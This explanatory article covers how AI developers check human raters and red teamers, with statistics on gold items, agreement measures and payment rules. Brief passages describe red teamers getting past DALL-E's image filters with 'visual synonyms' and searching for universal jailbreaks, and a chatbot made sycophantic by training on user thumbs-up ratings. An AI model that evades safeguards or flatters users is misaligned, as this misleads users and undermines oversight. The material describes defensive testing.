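# Checking Human Raters and Red Teamers: Gold Items, Calibration and Screening Tests

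## What raters and red teamers do, and what can be wrong with their work

AI developers pay raters to judge, label or rank items, most often answers written by a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). Raters are also called annotators, labelers or evaluators. Developers pay red teamers to try to make an AI system behave badly in order to find its faults. Developers need to know whether raters and red teamers are skilled, careful and honest, but this is hard to check because they hire these people to provide answers they don't already have.

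### The work and what depends on it

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media that drew on internal documents, describes how OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies. A contractor first reads a prompt that a real user typed, sometimes with a short summary of the user's earlier requests. The contractor then writes down what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies. Under one instruction guide, an excellent reply addresses the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also watch for sycophancy, meaning flattery or needless agreement, and for replies in which the chatbot presents itself as a person.

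OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document obtained by Cox (2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Some contractors only review other contractors' work, and some have lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

Ratings matter mainly because developers train models on them. Developers usually collect many ratings and use them to build a reward model, a program that predicts how highly a rater would score an answer. They then adjust the chatbot until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. A rating error therefore affects more than the item where it occurred. If raters consistently reward confident mistakes, the chatbot learns to make them.

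Developers and researchers also use ratings to decide which of two models is better, and increasingly to check whether an automatic judge (a language model that grades other models) can be trusted. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tracked this second use at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language). The share of papers in which people and an automatic judge assessed the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. When an automatic judge is checked against human ratings, errors in those ratings make the check less accurate.

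Red teamers produce prompts and tactics that defeat a system's defences, and describe the harm that follows. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives an example from DALL-E, the company's image generator. Testers got sexually explicit pictures past the filters by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. Outside testers also bring knowledge, for example of regional politics, law or medicine, that a developer's staff may lack. OpenAI uses some of their findings to design automated tests, so one person's discovery can affect how the company measures later models.

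Much of this work goes to specialist firms. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) names Deloitte as the tester for biological risks and Nemesys Insights for radiological and nuclear ones. Amazon chose its partners for their standing in the industry, their red teaming for other developers and their contributions to emerging standards. Developers now use automated attacks alongside human ones. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI combined expert testers with more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent searching for universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards on many different requests. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, works on a fix and tests again.

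A rater's mistake is recorded in the data, where a second rater can find it. A red teamer's most serious mistake is harder to find, because it is usually a failure to try an attack, which leaves no record. When a red teamer reports no faults, a reader can't tell from the report alone whether the system is safe or the testing was weak.

### Four causes of bad work

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about tenancy law. The reply is friendly and well organised, but it gets the notice period wrong. Four raters give it top marks. One does not know the law. Another stopped reading after the first paragraph. A third noticed the error but thought the guide put clarity and tone ahead of detail. The fourth also noticed it and gave top marks to spoil the data.

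The four ratings look identical in a spreadsheet, yet they call for different remedies:

- Lack of skill calls for training, or for a different person.
- Lack of effort calls for better pay, shorter shifts or closer supervision. Lessons in tenancy law do nothing for someone who is not reading.
- A different standard calls for a clearer guide and some discussion of hard cases, and the discussion may show that the rater had the better reading of the guide.
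- Dishonesty calls for detection and removal. Training may only teach a dishonest rater what careful work looks like.

The same rater can give bad ratings for more than one reason. A contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose between answers at random, paying "zero attention to the results", or deliberately chose the worst one. Choosing at random is a lack of effort and adds noise that other people's ratings dilute, whereas deliberately choosing the worst answer is sabotage and pushes the model in the wrong direction. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. This is a single anonymous account, so it shows that such conduct happens, but not how often.

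Red teamers' work can go wrong for the same reasons. A tester who doesn't know chemistry may not recognise that a model's instructions for making a toxin would work. Another may only paste in last year's jailbreaks. Two testers may disagree about whether a lurid short story counts as harmful, and a dishonest tester may pad a report with invented findings or withhold a real one.

Poor ratings can come from the task as well as the rater. In *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018) surveyed research on crowdsourcing, the practice of giving small tasks to many people through an open call. They distinguished between workers' skills, motivation and cheating, but also counted the task itself as a source of poor quality. In studies they reviewed, workers performed better when task descriptions were clearer. If a guide is confusing, replacing the raters will not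 improve the results.

### Accuracy, reliability and validity

Three terms help distinguish these problems. Accuracy is the share of a rater's answers that are correct, so measuring it requires some way of knowing the correct answer. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same item agree. Validity is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure. Daniel and colleagues note that crowdsourcing researchers often call a worker "reliable" when they mean accurate. The stricter sense, from psychometrics (the study of psychological measurement), is more useful here because raters can agree with each other and still be wrong.

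In the tenancy example, if none of three raters knows the correct notice period and all three mark the reply as correct, they agree perfectly and their accuracy on that item is zero. Disagreement on a question with one right answer shows that at least one rater is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that any of them is right.

Validity can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy reports that OpenAI added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company later acknowledged that the change had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who pressed thumbs-up may have honestly reported that an answer pleased them, but OpenAI wanted to know whether it helped them.

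Some questions, such as how warm a reply should be, have no answer key, so accuracy has no clear meaning for them. Developers can still check whether raters agree with each other about warmth and whether the raters' idea of it matches the developers' own.

### How much agreement is due to chance

Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who pay no attention will still agree some of the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the standard correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement that two raters reached with the agreement to expect if each had handed out labels at random, at their usual rates:

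κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Take two raters who check a chatbot's answers for safety. Each calls 95% of the answers safe, and they agree on 92% of them, which sounds excellent. By chance alone, both would say "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of answers and both would say "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The counts for 1,000 answers make the trouble plain:

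| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Of the 50 answers that rater A flagged as unsafe, rater B flagged only 10. The two raters barely agree on which answers are unsafe, and that is the judgment that matters if the purpose of the work is to find them.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, to numerical scales as well as categories, and to data with gaps.

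Both measures become unstable when one label is very rare. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which people read research papers and recorded, among other things, whether each paper gave its raters' country of origin. The readers agreed 88.7% of the time, yet alpha was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The researchers attributed this to the very small number of papers that gave the information, rather than to real disagreement. When a rare category gets a low score, it is therefore worth checking the counts before blaming the raters. A high score can also mislead, because correcting for chance does not remove errors that raters share.

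### When to check, and how many researchers say they did

Checks before the work starts include credential reviews, practice rounds, and qualification tests that a person must pass to get paid tasks. These checks mostly measure skill and understanding of the standard. They show less about effort, because someone who concentrates for a twenty-minute test may have stopped reading the tasks by the third week.

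Checks during the work are more likely to catch that. A supervisor can slip in gold items, whose answers the developer already knows, or attention checks, which anyone who reads the question can answer. Regular review by colleagues can also reveal drift, a gradual change in a rater's standard.

After raters finish, a developer can compare them with one another, take a majority vote, ask an expert to settle disputes or discard some ratings. By then it has paid for the work, and it can easily mistake one cause of disagreement for another. In one study that Daniel and colleagues cite, researchers classed workers as cheaters if they disagreed with the majority more than 67% of the time, a rule that could also exclude a lone expert among beginners.

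It is hard to establish how common any of this is in practice, but two reviews from 2026 counted what researchers disclose. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 NLP papers published between 2018 and 2025, counting each task separately because one paper may describe several.

| Authors described | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
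|---|---|---|
| Screening of crowd workers | 186 (24.3%) | 341 (17.9%) |
| Training of raters | 99 (12.9%) | 399 (21.0%) |
| Filtering or other quality control afterwards | 215 (28.1%) | 454 (23.9%) |

Over the whole period, authors described training for 18.7% of tasks. The apparent decline in screening is probably misleading, because researchers were moving away from crowdsourcing. Only 358 tasks in the earlier period and 476 in the later one relied on crowd workers. If all the screened tasks used crowd workers, the share of crowdsourced tasks with screening rose from about 52% to about 72%. Over the same years, the share of tasks that used raters with specialist knowledge rose from 19.2% to 37.2%.

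The filtering row is the least reliable. When two people independently coded the same tasks by hand, their agreement (alpha) was 0.19 for filtering, compared with 0.63 for training and 0.67 for screening.

Mei and colleagues manually reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on evaluating longer texts written by models. Only 6% described filtering the data, for instance with attention checks, and 22% described any procedure for ensuring quality, such as training or pilot studies. Forty-six percent reported on agreement between raters, and about half included the guidelines the raters followed. The median number of raters, where reported, was three. The coding was lenient, since a paper got credit for any mention, however brief.

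Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that an author who does not mention a check may still have made one, so these figures measure only how often authors report checks. They also come from research papers and may not carry over to commercial operations such as Project Lily. Still, a reader of a published comparison of two models often cannot judge the raters it relied on.

### Four views of how to find out

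Researchers and developers disagree about the best way to learn whether a rater or red teamer does good work. Some would test people on items with known answers and count how many they get right. Others would infer each person's reliability from how much that person agrees with others who judged the same items. A third group would train everyone to a common standard and check that they keep to it. A fourth would choose people for their expertise and record, and then trust their judgment.

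## The case for testing raters on items with known answers

Gold items are the most direct way to find out whether a rater answers correctly. If a housing lawyer has already marked the tenancy-law reply as incorrect, raters who approve it fail the item, even if they all agree with one another.

Whole groups sometimes make the same error. In one of the datasets that Liu, Steyvers and Ihler used for *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, and every one of them tended to guess too low. More students would have given a steadier average that was still too low. Researchers can use a few items with known prices to measure how far each student's guesses fall short, then correct that student's other guesses.

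Advocates of gold items also say that developers can use them to correct and motivate raters. Showing raters the correct answer after a mistake helps anyone who has misread the guide, and tying pay to the score gives raters a reason to keep concentrating.

### Writing and placing the items

A developer usually starts by sampling the tasks that raters will do. Experts answer these independently, compare their answers and settle the differences. They drop any item on which reasonable people still differ, since a wrong answer there is weak evidence about the rater.

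Some faulty items get through anyway. *SemStyle* (2018), a paper on a system that writes image captions in different styles, used clear examples as gold items for the crowd workers who rated the captions. Workers consistently got a few of these items wrong, so those were revised or removed. The set also grew to include items on which all three raters had agreed. This saves expert time, but any mistake the three raters shared goes into the answer key.

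The next step is to balance the answer classes so that no single answer is right most of the time. If 95% of a chatbot's answers are safe and the gold items have the same mix, a rater who marks everything as safe scores 95% and never finds an unsafe answer. Ipeirotis (2011), in a talk on crowdsourcing, described such a worker, who was sorting websites into G (suitable for everyone) and X (adult). The worker's estimated accuracy was 99.9% on the G sites and 0.8% on the X sites, because the worker had marked almost everything G. An overall error rate can hide this, so a developer should also check accuracy on each class.

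The mix of correct answers among the gold items may also affect how people judge the ordinary items. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, had workers label a retailer's search results as matching the query, not matching it, off topic or spam. In their test set, 82.7% of the results were "not matching", which is also the accuracy a worker would get by always giving that answer. They split 255 workers among five versions of the task, in which the share of "not matching" gold items ran from 8% to 84%. Majority-vote labels were most accurate (87.7%) in the version with the most even mix of gold items, and 85% accurate when the gold items mirrored the real mix.

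Le and colleagues think workers learn which answer is usual and then overlook the exceptions. But individual accuracy was highest (79%) with the most skewed gold items, and only 17 to 37 workers passed the training in each version, so the experiment is weak evidence that balance improves the labels. The case for balance rests mainly on the fact that a rater who always gives the same answer can score well on a skewed set.

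Le and colleagues also placed their gold items in a typical way. Each worker first had to get through a quiz of 20 gold items, with an explanation after every mistake, and workers who failed it received no pay. After that, workers saw five gold items for every 20 ordinary ones. Workers whose accuracy fell too low got a warning to reread the instructions, and the platform blocked those who did not improve.

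Recent AI work uses the same elements. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied image generators that confuse the meanings of words such as "palm", and needed people to check whether a picture showed two meanings at once. They managed 1,436 raters using training, an exam, gold items, daily task limits and blocks based on response time. The raters completed 438,667 labelling tasks.

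A project can run out of gold items. *SemStyle* never gave a worker the same gold item twice, so the size of its gold set limited how much work each person could do. At the rate Le and colleagues used, a rater who judges 1,000 ordinary items needs 250 gold items in addition to the 20 at the start.

### What a pass mark can separate

Small tests make many mistakes about people. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the quiz has 10 gold items and the pass mark is 7. If a rater is right with probability p on every item, independently of the others, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 7, 8, 9 and 10 right:

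P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), for k = 7 to 10

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items the rater gets right. For a rater who is right 60% of the time, the chances of getting 7, 8, 9 and 10 items right are 21.5%, 12.1%, 4.0% and 0.6%, which add up to about 38%. The table compares this quiz with a 40-item quiz that has the same 70% pass mark.

| Rater's true accuracy | Chance of passing: 7 of 10 | Chance of passing: 28 of 40 |
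|---|---|---|
| 50% (flips a coin) | 17% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 38% | 13% |
| 70% | 65% | 58% |
| 80% | 88% | 96% |

A 10-item test passes about one in six raters who answer by coin flip, and fails 12% of raters who are right 80% of the time. A 40-item test passes fewer than one in a hundred of the coin-flippers and fails only 4% of the good raters. Raters whose accuracy is exactly at the pass mark have close to an even chance of passing, however long the test is.

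The quiz's effect on the workforce depends on who applies. If 100 people apply, 20 of whom answer by coin flip, 30 of whom are right 60% of the time and 50 of whom are right 80% of the time, about 59 will pass the short quiz, and a quarter of those who pass will be from the two weaker groups. About 52 will pass the long quiz, and 8% of those will be from the two weaker groups.

Raising the pass mark works less well than adding items. If the developer keeps 10 items and requires 8 correct answers, a rater with 60% accuracy passes only 17% of the time, but a rater with 80% accuracy now fails 32% of the time.

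These figures assume that all items are equally hard and that errors are independent. If three of the ten items depend on the same line of the guide, a rater who misreads that line loses three points, and the quiz provides less information than ten independent items would.

Hidden gold items give a developer more evidence about each rater as the work goes on. On the schedule that Le and colleagues used, a rater has answered 40 gold items after 80 ordinary ones, so the opening quiz can serve as a rough filter while the running score determines who stays. Checking the score after every item risks blocking good raters, since even they will have an unlucky run sooner or later. A developer can reduce that risk by waiting for a minimum number of items before blocking anyone.

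Measuring accuracy better also makes it possible to use fewer raters. In simulations for *Cheaper and Better* (2015), 31 workers of differing accuracy answered 10 gold items each and then labelled 1,000 two-choice items. A method that selected workers by their gold scores always chose fewer than ten of them, and its labels were more accurate than those of a rival method that used the whole budget. The results improved further with more gold items, because the estimates of each worker's accuracy became less noisy.

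### How many are enough

Each gold item a rater answers takes the place of a new item they could have labelled. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out the best balance between gold and new items for tasks in which people estimate a number, such as a price or the margin of victory in a football game.

In their simplest model, each worker's estimate is the true value, plus a personal bias that is the same on every item, plus random noise. Each worker answers ℓ items in total, of which k are gold (they call these control items). The method has two stages:

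1. Average each worker's errors on the k gold items to estimate that worker's bias.
2. Subtract the estimated bias from the worker's other answers, then average the corrected answers from all the workers who saw the same item.

If σ² is the variance of the noise and r is the number of workers who answer each ordinary item, the expected squared error of the final estimates is

(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k)

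Using more gold items shrinks the second factor, because it gives better estimates of the biases. It also reduces r, because each worker has only ℓ − k answers left for ordinary items. With the number of workers and ordinary items fixed, the error is therefore proportional to (1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k), which is smallest when k is close to the square root of ℓ.

For a worker who answers 100 items, the exact optimum is 9:

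| Gold items out of 100 | Squared error compared with the best choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% higher |
| 5 | 3% higher |
| 9 | lowest |
| 20 | 7% higher |
| 50 | 67% higher |

The middle of the table is flat, so a developer need not hit the number exactly. The two extremes are costly.

The multiplier changes if workers differ in other ways. If they have no bias but some are noisier than others, the rule becomes √(2ℓ), or about 14 items in 100. If they differ in both bias and noise, it becomes √(3ℓ), or about 17. Both rules are approximations for large numbers of items and workers.

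Liu, Steyvers and Ihler tested the simplest version on two real datasets. It gave close to the best number of gold items for 386 people's forecasts of American football games. It gave too few for the students' price estimates, but this made the final estimates only slightly less accurate.

The rule applies when workers give numerical estimates, each has a fixed quota of items, and the two-stage method is used, conditions that people who quote it can easily miss. Most importantly, it is meant to make the combined estimates as accurate as possible, so each person can be measured roughly as long as the errors average out. Deciding whether to keep or dismiss someone requires a more precise measurement. For 100 items the rule suggests about 10 gold items, but more than a third of raters who are right only 60% of the time would pass a 10-item test with a pass mark of 7.

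Another method scores workers on all their answers at once, combining their gold scores with their agreement with others on the ordinary items. It needs far fewer gold items, about the number of answers per worker divided by the square root of the number of ordinary items. With 100 answers per worker and 10,000 items to label, that is one gold item per worker. But the saving depends on having the right model of how workers err. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated workers who had biases and then analysed the data as if they had none. The combined method then worked best when almost half of each worker's quota was gold items, and even then its estimates were worse than those of the two-stage method. For an advocate of gold items, this is a good reason to use more of them than the combined method seems to need.

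### Generating gold items and showing the answers

Expert time is the main expense, and one way to save it is to generate gold items with a program. Oleson and colleagues proposed this in 2011 under the name programmatic gold. The program starts with an item whose correct answer is known and alters it so that the answer changes in a known way. For example, it could change a date or swap two names in a summary that an expert has confirmed as accurate, and raters should then mark the summary as inaccurate. Planted faults, used to test red teamers, rest on the same idea. One confirmed summary can yield many gold items, and the developer can choose alterations that match the mistakes raters make. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, cite this work as evidence that developers can use more gold items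 per task without raising costs. The method works best for errors that are easy to create, and it is hard to see how a program would create others, such as a reply that is slightly too warm.

Developers traditionally keep gold items secret, but they can also reveal each one after the rater has answered it. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested this "visible gold" on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers drew a box around every face in photographs that each contained 1 to 14 faces. After a gold item, the worker saw the correct boxes next to their own, with the number of faces missed and a score for each box. The score was the area where the worker's box and the correct box overlapped, divided by the total area the two covered, and a missed face scored zero.

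| Condition | Mean score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No visible gold | 73.7 |
| Gold items at the start only | 75.5 |
| One gold item for every four ordinary ones | 75.5 |
| Frequent at first, then rarer | 75.7 |
| One for every four, with a bonus in place of a warning | 74.7 |
| Improved version | 79.3 |

Adding feedback alone raised the score by about two points. The schedule of gold items made little difference to the average score, but quality declined as people did more tasks when there were no visible gold items or when they came only at the start. Quality held steady when gold items continued throughout. The schedule that began with frequent gold items placed them at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, then dropped to one in twenty. Over 100 tasks it used 11 gold items, compared with 20 for the regular schedule. Promising a bonus for good scores worked no better than warning people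 that poor scores would exclude them from future tasks.

The improved version kept the front-loaded schedule and added a banner showing workers their running accuracy and the pay tier it put them in. It also gave anyone who failed a gold item another one immediately, and blocked workers who failed three in a row and had a low average. Most of the gain came on photographs with many faces, where the work was most tedious. By contrast, paying workers more for crowded photographs had lowered the mean score to 69.1.

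The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from learning. Many workers left after a few tasks once they encountered the checks, and the improved version also blocked some, so the people who remained may have been better to begin with. This matters to a developer deciding whether to invest in training, though hardly to one who only wants good labels. All the workers had already passed a screening test, so the gain came on top of ordinary vetting. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite another set of experiments in which training with gold items improved performance by 5% and cut working time by 40% across four kinds of task, including spam detection and transcription.

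Feedback also lets raters check the answer key. A worker who sees the listed answer can object if it looks wrong, which isn't possible if raters never learn which items were gold. But revealing an item makes it recognisable to that worker and to anyone they tell.

### Double or nothing

Crowd workers usually earn a fixed amount per task, so they lose money by admitting that they don't know. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes it worthwhile to skip a question when unsure. The developer picks a confidence threshold T and hides G gold items among the questions. Each gold item gets a score s, which is 1/T for a correct answer, 1 for a skipped question and 0 for a wrong answer. The payment is then

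minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T^G × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_G

In Shah and Zhou's example, there are three gold items, T is one half, the minimum payment is zero and the maximum is 80 cents. The reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with every correct gold answer. One wrong answer reduces it to zero. Someone who gets two right and skips the third earns 40 cents.

The rule encourages honesty because workers maximize their expected pay by answering when their confidence exceeds T and skipping otherwise. Answering multiplies expected pay by the worker's confidence divided by T, while skipping leaves it unchanged. If T is one half, answering multiplies expected pay by 1.2 for a worker who is 60% sure and by 0.8 for one who is 40% sure. Workers don't know which questions are gold, so the same reasoning applies to every question. For yes-or-no questions, T has to be above one half because even a blind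 guess is right half the time.

Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only rule that both rewards honest skipping and meets a condition they call "no free lunch", under which a worker whose attempted gold answers are all wrong gets the minimum payment. Although the condition covers only workers with no correct gold answers, together with the skipping requirement it reduces pay to the minimum after a single mistake. A worker who has one gold answer wrong and has skipped the rest earns the minimum, say zero. If that worker instead answers one of the skipped questions with confidence exactly T, the expected pay must be the same as for skipping, which is zero. Payments can't be negative, so the worker must earn zero even if the answer is correct. Repeating the argument for the remaining questions shows that no number of correct answers can make up for the wrong one.

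The severity of Shah and Zhou's rule keeps payments to spammers low. Under a rule that adds up points for each gold item, someone who guesses on two-choice questions earns half the maximum on average, or 40 cents in the example, however many gold items there are. Under Shah and Zhou's rule, the guesser earns an average of 10 cents with three gold items and less than a tenth of a cent with ten.

Shah and Zhou ran nine experiments on Mechanical Turk, including image labelling and speech transcription. In each, 35 workers received ordinary pay per correct answer, 35 could skip questions under the new rule, and 35 used a version with several confidence levels. Workers under the new rules made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted. In the five multiple-choice experiments, majority votes were also more accurate in most comparisons, often with half the errors or fewer, and total pay was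 similar or lower. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes later designs that let workers revise their answers after seeing someone else's.

Shah and Zhou call these results preliminary because people who have only a few minutes with an unfamiliar pay rule may not work out how to respond to it. Workers on ordinary pay also had no option to skip, so some of the improvement may have come from that option rather than from the pay rule.

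Even careful raters will often lose their bonus under this rule. A rater who answers 20 gold items, with a 95% chance of getting each one right, has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake and earning only the minimum. Shah and Zhou reply that workers do many small tasks a day, so good and bad luck even out. That is less convincing for a contractor whose tasks take an hour each. An error in the answer key would be worse, because everyone who answered that item correctly would lose their bonus.

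### Gold items for preference ratings

Much of the work of training chatbots is choosing the better of two replies, and often neither choice is clearly wrong. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked how gold items could work for these comparisons. They began with a principal-agent model, the standard economic model of an employer who cannot observe how hard an employee works. The rater chooses a level of effort, which in one version is the probability of judging a pair of replies carefully rather than picking at random. The company estimates that effort from n gold items and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test.

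Longer tests reduce the role of luck only slowly, because raters in the model adjust their effort to the test. If their effort stayed fixed comfortably above the pass mark, the chance of an unfair failure would fall exponentially with the number of gold items, n. But as the test becomes more accurate, raters can let their effort slip towards the pass mark with little risk of losing the bonus, and luck matters more there. Even if the company adjusts the pass mark and the bonus to keep effort where it wants it, the variance in who gets the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 gold items to 400 cuts it by a little more than half.

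Liu, Cai and colleagues also considered paying raters in proportion to their average gold score. That brings the company closer to its ideal outcome as n grows, but gives it less control over how much effort raters choose. In both cases they treat quality as a matter of effort, so their model doesn't account for a rater who tries hard but doesn't know tenancy law.

They drew two criteria for choosing gold items from the model:

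- The answer should be highly certain. If careful raters split evenly on a pair of replies, nobody can tell a considered choice from a random one.
- The item should look like the ordinary ones and come from the same mix, so that raters treat it in the same way.

Keeping the same mix conflicts with balancing the answer classes when one answer is much more common than the others. The conflict is smaller for pairs of replies, because the developer can randomise which reply comes first.

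To find suitable items cheaply, they used a reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer each reply, and selected the pairs where it was furthest from 50%. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. They suggest that experts then check the selected pairs. This matters because reward models learn from earlier raters, so a mistake those raters shared could otherwise be treated as the correct answer.

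Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their selection of gold items on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid studies. Each person chose the safer reply in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold items, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold items were ordinary pairs that the reward model had selected. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which reply to select, as an attention check. The researchers used the remaining seven pairs to measure the quality of each person's work.

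| Type of gold item | Accuracy on the other seven: both gold items right | Accuracy on the other seven: at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of gold item separated better raters from worse ones. The gap was wider with the ordinary-looking pairs, but only by about four points, and with seven questions per person, a single answer changes an individual's accuracy by 14 points. The seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the result may not extend to close calls. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that realistic gold items may also make people more careful, but they could not test this because every participant was given both gold items and a bonus.

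## The case for inferring reliability from agreement between raters

Developers often ask several people to rate the same answer, because one person's judgment is noisy. These overlapping ratings are evidence about the raters as well as the answer. If one rater keeps disagreeing with colleagues who mostly agree with one another, something is probably wrong with that rater's work, and the developer can notice this without writing any gold items.

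Advocates of this approach point out that gold tests leave much of the evidence unused. On the schedule that Le and colleagues used, only five answers in every 25 counted towards a worker's running score, whereas a statistical model of agreement uses all 25. The model needs no expert answer key, so it suits work for which experts are scarce or expensive. Raters also can't identify the test items and put less effort into the rest, because every item counts. However, the approach requires more than one person to rate the same item, since an item with only one rater provides almost no evidence of that rater's reliability.

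Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the correct answers. They were working on medical records, where several doctors take the same patient's history, their notes differ, and nobody has the true version. A developer has a similar problem, because getting the correct labels requires knowing which raters to trust, and finding that out seems to require the correct labels.

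### The Dawid and Skene model

The unknowns in the model are the true label of every item, how common each label is, and a confusion matrix for every rater, which is a table of how often the rater gives each label to items of each true label. With only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", each matrix can be summarized by two numbers, the share of unsafe answers that the rater flags and the share of safe answers that the rater passes.

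If the developer knew the confusion matrices, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each label:

P(true label is k) ∝ (how common k is) × (each rater's chance of giving the label they gave, if k is true, multiplied together)

Multiplying the chances assumes that raters err independently of one another once the true label is fixed. Much of the later criticism concerns that assumption.

The formula can give a minority label a higher probability than the majority's label. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and the rest to category 2. Two raters put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. But the first two raters mislabel 40% and 30% of category 2 items as category 1, while the third mislabels only 10% of category 1 items. Category 1 gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 =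 0.00975, and category 2 gets 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The minority label therefore has an 89% chance of being right.

In practice the developer knows neither the labels nor the matrices, and estimates them in turn:

1. Start with a guess at the labels, such as the share of votes each one received.
2. Treat those shares as the truth and work out each rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label, then go back to step 2.

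This is the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure". It stops when the estimates no longer change.

### One round by hand

Suppose three raters check five chatbot answers, and rater C calls every answer safe without reading it. The starting probabilities are vote shares, as in Raykar and Yu (2012), *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*.

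| Item | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Chance of "unsafe" at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | 67% | 83% |
| 5 | unsafe | safe | safe | 33% | 24% |

The starting chances add up to 1.67 unsafe items and 3.33 safe ones, so a third of the items count as unsafe. Rater B flagged items 3 and 4, which account for 1.33 of the 1.67, so B's estimated rate of catching unsafe answers is 80%. The same sum for the other raters gives:

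| | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 100% | 60% |
| Rater B | 80% | 80% |
| Rater C | 0% | 100% |

When we recalculate item 3, "unsafe" gets 1/3 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.267 and "safe" gets 2/3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.053, so the chance that the answer is unsafe rises to 83%. Rater C says "safe" whatever the truth is, so C's vote contributes a factor of 1 to both products and doesn't affect the result. Simply counting agreements with the majority would have made C look more reliable, because C sided with the majority on three items out of five.

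Further rounds bring items 3 and 4 close to 100% and settle item 5 at about 17%. The figure for item 5 is unreliable, because the five rows fit equally well whether A caught an unsafe answer that B missed or A raised a false alarm. They fit any probability for item 5 equally well. The estimate leans towards "safe" only because the starting guess included C's uninformative vote. If the calculation starts from A and B alone, item 5 stays at 50%. Resolving it would require another informative rater and many more items.

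With enough data, the Dawid and Skene model can do much better than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve raters, two of whom tended to give the wrong answer. All twelve missed true matches more often than they raised false alarms. With three ratings per item, the model recovered 88.1% of the labels, compared with 79.4% for voting. The advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points in a version that left out the two adversarial raters and made errors independent of the class. The simulated raters had fixed error rates that fit the model, which real people may not have.

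### Weak raters and spammers

A pass mark based on overall accuracy can rank a spammer above someone who is trying. Raykar and Yu proposed a score that avoids this. For two labels it is

S = (share of unsafe answers flagged + share of safe answers passed − 1)²

Despite its name, a *low* "spammer score" is the bad result. It is 0 when the rater's answers have no connection with the truth and 1 when they determine it completely. Here are four invented raters working on a batch in which 80% of the answers are safe:

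| Rater | Unsafe flagged | Safe passed | Accuracy | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| Honest, with little skill | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.09 |
| Over-cautious | 95% | 40% | 51% | 0.12 |
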